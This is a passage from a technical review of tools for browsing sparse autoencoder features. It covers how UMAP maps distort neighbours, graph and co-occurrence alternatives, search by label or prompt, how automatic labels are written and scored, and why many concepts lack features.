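Longer distances on the map were no more reliable. Data from mouse embryos contained more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells that were all about equally far from one another. That distance was small in some groups and large in others, but the UMAP map scattered both kinds in the same way, so a reader couldn't have told them apart.

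Within such groups, and within groups of nearest neighbours, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest was between 4 and 200 times as high on the map as in the original data. Geometry alone doesn't require so much distortion in a small group. For example, seven points at the centre and corners of a regular hexagon have a ratio of only 2. But UMAP also has to place thousands of other cells on the map, and it isn't designed to preserve these distances.

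The choice of k also mattered. Chari and Pachter mapped cells from embryos that developed inside and outside the womb, first with k = 5 and then with k = 50. At one setting but not the other, some groups of cells seemed to exist in only one kind of embryo. On a feature map, changing k could similarly create or remove a group that seems to exist in only one dictionary.

Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant, to show how arbitrary UMAP and t-SNE maps can be. By their measures of distances between and within cell types, the elephant was about as faithful to the data as UMAP and t-SNE. They conclude that UMAP and t-SNE maps are counterproductive even for exploring data.

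Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected to the measures, because UMAP and t-SNE aren't designed to preserve distances. They measured neighbours instead:

| Measure | UMAP and t-SNE | Elephant and two-dimensional PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a cell's 10 nearest neighbours that the map preserves | Over 15%, but under 40% | Under 5% |
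| How often a cell's neighbours on the map correctly predict its type | Over 90% | Under 62% |

The cell types in these tests came from earlier clustering of the same data, which might have favoured maps that show clusters. So Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated cells whose true types they knew. Again, only UMAP and t-SNE separated the types.

This is a good answer to the claim that UMAP is as arbitrary as an elephant. But the exact neighbours on a map are still unreliable, since at least six of a cell's ten true neighbours were typically missing. The two rows of the table are consistent if most neighbours on the map come from the right region of the original space but are not the closest points in it. On a feature map, we could then trust a cluster of base64 features without knowing which of them are most similar to each other.

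The two sides agree that the maps distort distances and shouldn't be used for further calculations, but disagree about whether they are useful for exploring data. Chari and Pachter argue that readers can't tell which patterns are distortions, so they tend to adjust the settings until the map shows what they expected. Lause and colleagues reply that a map can suggest a hypothesis, which researchers then test on the original data. De Bodt and colleagues, including UMAP's co-creator Leland McInnes, take the same view in their review and give examples from their own work, including a map of research abstracts that revealed unexpected clusters of retracted papers. Even Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploration.

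Exploration is easier to justify with feature maps than with many maps of cells, because someone who suspects that two neighbouring features are related can open both pages and calculate their similarity within a minute. False neighbours therefore do little harm, but missing neighbours do more because the map gives the reader no reason to compare them. The biological percentages may not apply to features, whose directions don't contain the same kind of measurement noise as gene counts.

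### Structure that a general map can hide

A map can also place related features together without showing how they are related. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites Engels and colleagues (2024), who found clusters of SAE features that together represent something with more than one dimension. The best-known examples are the days of the week and the months of the year, which form circles. The circles become visible when researchers cluster the features and then project each cluster separately.

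A small invented example shows why the separate projection matters. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for each day, and their directions are:

d_j = (0.96, 0.28 cos θ_j, 0.28 sin θ_j)

The first number represents what all days have in common. The other two place day j on a circle, where θ_j increases by a seventh of a turn from one day to the next. Neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.97, and the days furthest apart have 0.85. All seven are therefore far more similar to each other than to most of the dictionary.

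If UMAP uses 15 neighbours, each day's neighbours include all six other days. The graph then shows that the seven features are connected, but hardly distinguishes Monday's link to Tuesday from its link to Thursday. The map will probably show a tight clump in no particular order. Using 2 neighbours would preserve the ring, because each day would be connected only to the days before and after it, but it would break up the rest of the map.

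When the seven features are projected on their own, subtracting their average direction, (0.96, 0, 0), removes the part they share and leaves only the circle. The circle fits in a plane without distortion, so PCA would easily recover it.

When a researcher projects hundreds of clusters, some will probably look interesting by chance. The order of the points is better evidence than the shape they form. If the starting point and direction don't matter, the seven days of the week placed at random around a circle would fall in the right order once in 360 tries, and the twelve months about once in 20 million.

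### Smaller maps and graphs of features

Projecting one cluster works well partly because it contains few features. Projecting fewer features can also make browsing more reliable, if readers have a good way to choose them.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, start from a list of concepts, such as foods and animals. Their tool retrieves features whose labels are similar to those concepts, then shows a UMAP map beside a graph. The graph uses a method called ball mapper:

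1. Choose a radius.
2. Pick features as centres until every feature is within that radius of at least one centre. The features around each centre form a ball.
3. Draw each ball as a node, and connect two nodes if their balls have a feature in common.

For example, if four features lie at positions 0, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 along a line and the radius is 1, a ball centred on 0 contains the first two and a ball centred on 1.6 contains the last three. Both contain the feature at 0.8, so the graph connects the two balls. The tool shrinks the radius by 10% at a time until no ball contains more than a set number of features, five by default.

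The graph is built from distances between the original vectors, so drawing it in two dimensions can't change which features share a ball. Long paths in the graph can still mislead readers. With ordinary distances, the centres of two connected balls can be up to two radii apart, so a path of five links can join features ten radii apart. Yan and colleagues show a path from computer science to mathematics. This is evidence of a chain of overlapping neighbourhoods, but it doesn't show that the features at its ends are similar.

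The tool was tried on dictionaries of about 65,000 features from each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. The tests used two lists, one of 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories and one of 1,683 academic subjects. For the everyday concepts, the UMAP maps of the middle layers had two large clusters, while the graphs had several smaller ones. One ball contained features for sugar, honey and bees, which link food with animals. Two features for music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP distorted their closeness.

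These examples show what the graph can add, but Yan and colleagues don't measure how often UMAP separates true neighbours or whether the graph helps readers draw better conclusions. The choice of features also depends on automatic labels. A search for "fox" kept finding features for Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour. That might be a real property of the model, but a reader would need to see the dataset examples to know whether "Fox" meant the animal, the broadcaster or both.

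The landmark map by Marcílio-Jr and Eler also shows fewer features at a time, which should reduce distortion. By the formula at the start of this section, if 36,864 features were equally distant, the largest distance between them on the map would be at least 191 times the smallest, compared with at least 3.5 times for 20 such features. But each level is still a UMAP map, and choosing good landmarks is a separate problem.

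They tested only one use case, with features from layer 27 of SmolLM2. Opening a group of punctuation features revealed one specialised in dashes and list markers, which a reader could easily have missed on a crowded map. They suggest looking for rare features among isolated points and landmarks that represent few other points. But the map is based on labels, so an isolated point may just have an unusual label. Feature density is a better measure of rarity. They don't report how well the map preserves neighbours.

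O'Neill and colleagues avoid maps altogether and group features that are active on the same texts. They count how many texts activate both features in a pair, then divide by the number that activate one of them:

C_ij / f_i

Here C_ij is the number of texts on which features i and j are both active, and f_i is the number on which i is active. Suppose a feature for galaxies is active on 1,000 texts, a feature for dwarf galaxies is active on 50, and both are active on 45. Dividing 45 by 50 gives 0.9, the fraction of texts activating the dwarf galaxy feature that also activate the broader one. Dividing 45 by 1,000 gives 0.045, the fraction of texts activating the broader feature that also activate the dwarf galaxy one.

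The method discards values below 0.1 and keeps the strongest links that form a tree. It then points each link from the more common feature to the rarer one, so broad features become parents of narrow ones. A tree can't show every relationship, since a narrow feature may belong under two broad ones. O'Neill and colleagues therefore remove the parents and rebuild the tree, which can reveal overlapping families.

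They tested this on 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts, using an SAE trained on one vector for each abstract. Families typically had five to seven features, and between 23% and 41% of features belonged to a family that a language model could describe well. In a clear hierarchy, the narrow features should occur with their parent much more often than with each other. They did so by a factor of 7 to 12 in astronomy but only 1.2 to 3.5 in computer science, where the hierarchy was much weaker. These results may not carry over to features inside a language model, because those are active on individual tokens, and related features may never be active on the same token.

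### Checking a feature's neighbours

Anyone who has the coordinates of a map and the vectors used to make it can measure how well it preserves a feature's neighbours:

1. Choose a feature i and a number of neighbours k, such as 10.
2. List the k features with the highest cosine similarity to i in the original space. Call this set N(i).
3. List the k features closest to i on the map. Call this set M(i).
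4. Count the features that are in both sets, and divide by k.

overlap(i) = |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

If four of the ten nearest features are in both lists, the overlap is 0.4. Lause and colleagues got their figures of 15% to 40% by averaging this overlap over many features. Step 2 must use the vectors that the map was made from, so a map of labels needs the label vectors instead of the feature directions.

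Chance gives a very low overlap on a large map. The public 2023 map has 4,608 features, so a random list of ten would contain any given neighbour about 0.2% of the time. An overlap of 15% is about 70 times the chance level, but it still means that most of the neighbours are wrong.

When a feature is close to i on the map but not in N(i), its rank in the full list of similarities to i shows how serious the mistake is. A feature ranked 25th out of 4,607 is still closely related to i, while one ranked 2,000th is a false neighbour. Looking up the features in N(i) that are missing from M(i) is just as useful, because a reader would not find them by browsing nearby points.

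The last step is to make the map again with another random seed and the same settings, then repeat the count. The overlap between the two sets of map neighbours, |M₁(i) ∩ M₂(i)| / k, measures how stable the neighbourhood is. Coenen and Pearce found UMAP's repeat runs strikingly similar, at least compared with t-SNE's, but warn that they can differ. A low overlap means that the seed strongly affects which features appear together, but a high overlap doesn't prove that the neighbours are right, because both runs usually start from the same calculated layout and can repeat the same mistake. For example, if a feature has the same ten neighbours on both maps but only three of them are in N(i), the other seven are wrong on both maps.

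## How does a reader find one feature among millions?

A reader has to find a feature before checking its neighbours. One person could read all 4,096 pages for the main dictionary of the 2023 study in about 68 hours, at a minute each. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet has 33,554,432 features, which would take about 280 years of full-time work at the same pace. Neuronpedia now offers a search across 50 million items, although these come from many models and include some vectors that are not SAE features. People see only a tiny part of such a collection, so their impression of it depends on how they choose which pages to open.

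### What is ready in advance and what needs the model

The public tools run a large body of text through the model and the SAE once for the whole dictionary and store the results, because doing this every time someone opened a feature page would be far too slow. Anything that involves a reader's own text requires a running model.

| What the reader sees | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted and suppressed tokens | The weights alone | In advance |
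| Examples, histogram and density | The model and SAE, run over a corpus | In advance |
| Label | A language model that reads the stored examples | In advance |
| Activations on the reader's own text | One run of the model and SAE | On request |
| Steered text | One run for each new token | On request |
| Attribution for a chosen prediction | One run and one backward pass | On request |

The user sets the amount of text, which matters most for rare features. An example in the documentation of *SAEDashboard*, a program that makes feature pages in bulk, uses 1,000 texts. If each text had 128 tokens, a feature active on an average of one token in a million would have an 88% chance of not being active on any of them. In that case its page would be empty, even though the feature might work well.

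### The public tools

Anthropic's 2023 interface covered only Anthropic's dictionaries. McDougall's sae_vis removed that limit. In 2024 Decode Research adapted sae_vis into *SAEDashboard*, which works with any SAE in the SAELens library, supports cross-layer transcoders, and can produce data in Neuronpedia's format.

Johnny Lin's Neuronpedia gives every feature its own link, as OpenAI's *Microscope* did for neurons. Visitors can also test a feature on their own text, vote on its label or propose another, and collect features in lists. Since March 2024, other programs have been able to request the same data. The site now holds more than five terabytes of data, covers recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and lets visitors use features to steer models.

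OpenAI extracted 16 million features from GPT-4, but its 2024 viewer gives visitors access to only 65,536 of them, or about 0.4%. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the note in the viewer that gives this limit.

### Searching by label or by prompt

The quickest way to look for a concept is to type it into a search box. Neuronpedia compares the meaning of the query with the meaning of each label, so "physician" can find a feature labelled "doctors". The tool by Yan and colleagues uses this search and by default keeps features whose labels have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the concept. A feature may never appear if its label is wrong or vague, or if the reader doesn't think to search for its concept.

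Running a prompt avoids the first problem, because the search then uses activations instead of labels. This was the main method of Templeton and colleagues. They entered a phrase such as "The Golden Gate Bridge", chose the token "Bridge", and listed the features with the highest activations on it:

1. the Golden Gate Bridge
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
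4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, again in several languages
5. names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

The list shows how many features one word can activate, and why labels still help a reader choose among them. On many prompts, however, the top features concern grammar, punctuation or individual words. Ranking by attribution helps if readers care about a particular prediction, but not if they want to find every feature for a topic.

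Templeton and colleagues used sets of prompts, keeping features that were active on every prompt about a concept and discarding those that were also active on contrasting prompts. Sometimes they had Claude write the prompts, for instance by asking it for examples of AIs pretending to be good. Contrasts were especially important for images, because some features were strongly active on many images regardless of content. After the team discarded features that were active on a picture of Taylor Swift, the top feature for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge was the same one the team had found using text. The next three were two features for San Francisco and its phone numbers, and one for landmarks and nature trails.

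A strict filter can also throw out the right feature. Suppose a feature is active on 86% of the texts that fit its concept, about the average sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured in dictionaries of a million features. If its misses are independent, it will be active on every prompt in a set of ten only 22% of the time. Requiring eight out of ten raises this to 85%, but also lets in more irrelevant features. The contrasting prompts matter too. If all the prompts about deception are stories and all the contrasting ones are news reports, the filter may just find features for fiction.

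Even a well-designed contrast shows only which features accompany a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared this kind of evidence with the effects of changing the features. Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature ranked first by association barely changed this, while zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, but broader tests gave similar results. Across four pairs of model and SAE, attribution correctly predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for association. Association can be right less than half the time because its prediction is zero for any feature that is inactive on the last token. Contrasting prompts, like example texts, therefore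 supply only candidate features for steering.

### Neighbours and random features

Once a reader has found one relevant feature, it is often worth opening the features with the most similar directions, such as those around the Golden Gate Bridge feature. These can include features that a search of the labels would miss. But the reader stays close to the starting point, so if a model represents deception in business and deception in games with quite different directions, a reader who starts from one may never reach the other.

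All of these methods favour features that match an idea the reader already has. Opening features at random avoids this bias and can turn up features the reader would not have thought to search for. Neuronpedia has a button for opening a random feature, and so did OpenAI's viewer. The most interesting feature Willison found there seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty.

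Looking at random features is also the best way to avoid judging a dictionary by hand-picked examples. About 12 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were active at least once in their sample. If only 1% of them were easy to interpret, there would still be 120,000 good examples, so a page of 50 impressive features would reveal almost nothing about the other 99%. The team compared random features from its smallest dictionary with random neurons. They read the pages of 50 of each by hand, and used Claude 3 Opus to label and test 100 of each. The features were significantly easier to interpret in both comparisons.

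If half the features in a random sample of 50 made sense, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Random sampling is also as likely to pick a feature that is active once in ten million tokens as one that is active once in a thousand, so the result describes the dictionary as a whole. A reader who wants to know about the features active on typical text would do better to sample tokens.

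### Ranking features for a particular task

Some newer tools use information about a task to rank features. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents one called SAEfarer, for models that sort texts into categories. The paper's example model sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, and its SAE has 6,144 features, eight of which are active on each token.

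For each feature, SAEfarer counts how many of the articles that activate it fall into each combination of true and predicted category. A reader can then search, for example, for features that are active on Sci/Tech articles misclassified as Business. If 200 articles activate a feature and the model makes this mistake on 30 of them, the feature scores 15%. Rare features can reach the top by luck, because a feature that is active on only two articles scores 100% if the model makes the mistake on both, so the table also shows how often each feature is active. The score doesn't account for how strongly the feature is active, and Kerrigan and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether the feature caused the mistake.

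Five Ph.D. students who already knew about SAEs tried the tool. After a tutorial and some practice, each student explored the news model for 30 minutes. On a standard usability questionnaire, they gave the tool 90, 70, 80, 80 and 75 out of 100, an average of 79, which counts as "good". The questionnaire measures how people felt about the tool. The study did not test whether the students reached correct conclusions about the model, or how they would have done with another tool.

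The students' complaints may be more useful than the average. They often asked to see whole articles, because the excerpts were sometimes too short to show what a feature meant or whether the dataset's own category was wrong. When someone copied an excerpt into the test box, the activations could differ from those on the page, which the surrounding text had affected. Most students also wanted to see all the features active on one text, and three wanted to search for features by the tokens that activate them. Some doubted the quality of the SAEs themselves, which an interface can't improve.

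Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a viewer for preference data, which developers use to train models and which pairs a preferred response with a rejected one to the same prompt. The viewer has one UMAP map of prompts and another of features. For each combination of topic and feature cluster, it calculates how much more active the features are on the preferred responses than on the rejected ones. By default, it ranks combinations by the part of this difference that is specific to each combination, so that a cluster that is more active on preferred responses for every topic doesn't fill the list.

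The viewer splits the data in half and hides a combination unless the difference has the same sign in both halves. This filter is weak on its own, since about 2,500 of every 5,000 combinations with no real difference would pass it by chance. The viewer also requires a minimum group size and shows the size of each difference relative to its uncertainty, which are better guides to whether a difference is real. Goodfire presents a large difference as a prediction that training on the data will change how the model uses those features. Testing that prediction would require training the model and measuring the features again.

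### How a language model writes a label

In 2023, OpenAI introduced the best-known method for writing labels from examples, which it applied to neurons. GPT-4 read text excerpts that showed a neuron's activations and wrote a label for the neuron. It then used only the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a set of texts. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

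OpenAI found that GPT-4's labels for GPT-2's 307,200 neurons were worse on average than labels written by people. It also found that larger models wrote better labels, and that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, the method worked less well when the model being explained was larger.

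*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more recent procedure that shows the labelling model a wider range of examples: up to ten of the strongest, plus five from each quarter of the feature's activations when these are sorted by strength. Two language models write labels and test each other's.

Examples that activate a feature less strongly can substantially change its label. In Kerrigan and colleagues' news model, one feature's strongest activations are all on text about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones are on text about international conflict in general. Another feature activates most strongly on the Space Shuttle, but also weakly on "shuttled" in an article about food and neglect. A label based only on the top examples would be too narrow for the first feature and would hide the second one's dependence on the word itself.

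A label can also be too vague to be useful. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which trains a model to describe features, filters its data with a prompt that discourages labels such as "things", "terms" and "important words". The prompt allows a list of terms only if they describe a single property of the marked text. It also rejects features whose marked words have unrelated meanings in similar-looking contexts, because a model can easily label the topic of the sentences instead of what activates the feature.

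### What a label's score measures

Predicting an activation for every token is only one way to score a label. Paulo and colleagues (2025) added two tests with yes-or-no answers, which Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, describes and then examines. In detection, the scoring model sees an excerpt and judges whether any token in it fits the label. In fuzzing, some tokens are already marked, and the model judges whether those tokens fit. The usual measure is:

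balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active excerpts accepted + share of inactive excerpts rejected)

A scorer that always answers "yes" gets ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as guessing.

Chen found that a simple rule can score very well on fuzzing without using the label. The stored tests on Neuronpedia for a GPT-2 dictionary use excerpts of 17 tokens, and in 91% of the excerpts where the feature is active, its strongest activation is on the middle token. For 500 random features, answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the program's code because Neuronpedia doesn't store them, but a second rule that uses only the number of marks, and not their exact positions, still scored 0.969.

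The language models may not have used these clues. In the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely gave the same answer. Chen also tested a commercial model on excerpts cut at random places, so that position was no clue to where the strongest activation was. Across 49 features, the model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 on average when it was given the right labels and 0.013 when it was given labels from other features, so the labels do contain real information. The features ranked similarly by score on both kinds of excerpt, with a correlation of 0.73, although scores were higher on the centred ones.

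A score of 0.84 on a feature page is therefore hard to interpret alone, and is more informative next to the scores of a shuffled label and the best simple rule on the same excerpts. Small score differences between competing labels for one feature are even harder to interpret. With ten excerpts per feature, the best label differed between two halves of the same data about as often as it differed between the two kinds of excerpt.

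Test excerpts can be too easy in other ways. Chen found that *delphi*, a widely used scoring program, had already shown the labelling model ten of the 50 active excerpts in each test. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate articles for writing and testing labels, and includes harder inactive excerpts, on which a feature with a similar direction is active. Suppose a feature is active only on baking instructions but is labelled "food". Random excerpts are rarely about food, so the label would correctly exclude nearly all of them and score well. Excerpts about restaurants and farming would show that the label is too broad.

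None of these tests shows whether a label describes a feature's effects. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats this as a separate claim and tests it by intervening on the neuron. *FADE* (2025) uses four measures (clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness) to assess the label itself, the feature's response to the concept, and the feature's causal role in the output. It found that methods based on a single measure often lead to incomplete or misleading labels. In a study of 250 Gemma features, *From Input to Output* (2026) has an AI agent investigate both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output before writing its label.

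People can use a good label to predict when a feature will be active. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels for 30 features and judged whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their combined judgements were right for 27 of the 30 passages. In all three mistakes, the feature was active when the experts had predicted it would not be, so those labels may have been slightly too narrow. One person with an average label would probably do worse, because the 30 features came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores and combining five people's answers removes some individual errors.

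### What no search can find

A reader can't find a feature that the dictionary lacks, however good the labels are. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. For each borough, they took the five most active features on the last token of a prompt about it, had Claude label them, and asked a person whether any label clearly singled out that borough. A borough feature that ranked sixth or lower, or had a poor label, would have counted as missing, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

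Rare concepts are the least likely to have their own feature. The team checked how often elements, cities, animals and foods appeared in its training text and whether each had a matching feature. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of active features in the dictionary. With 12 million active features, that is slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active features for the same chance.

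Making a dictionary larger adds fewer usable features than its size suggests:

| Features in the dictionary | Inactive on all 10 million test tokens | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | About 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many active features. Some inactive features may just be rare, since a feature that is active on one token in ten million has a 37% chance of not activating in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues expect better training methods to reduce the number of inactive features.

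Features don't capture all of a model's activity. The 2023 dictionary A/1 misses 21% of the improvement in prediction that its layer provides, and the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet miss up to 35% of the variance in the activations. These percentages measure different things, and neither measures how many concepts are missing. Failing to find a feature for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't learned it. Asking the model directly, as the team did with the boroughs, is a better test.

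Templeton and colleagues also suspect that large models spread many features across several layers, so a dictionary for the middle layer might capture only part of such a feature. They have no estimate of how many features the model has in total, but think they are quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding them all.
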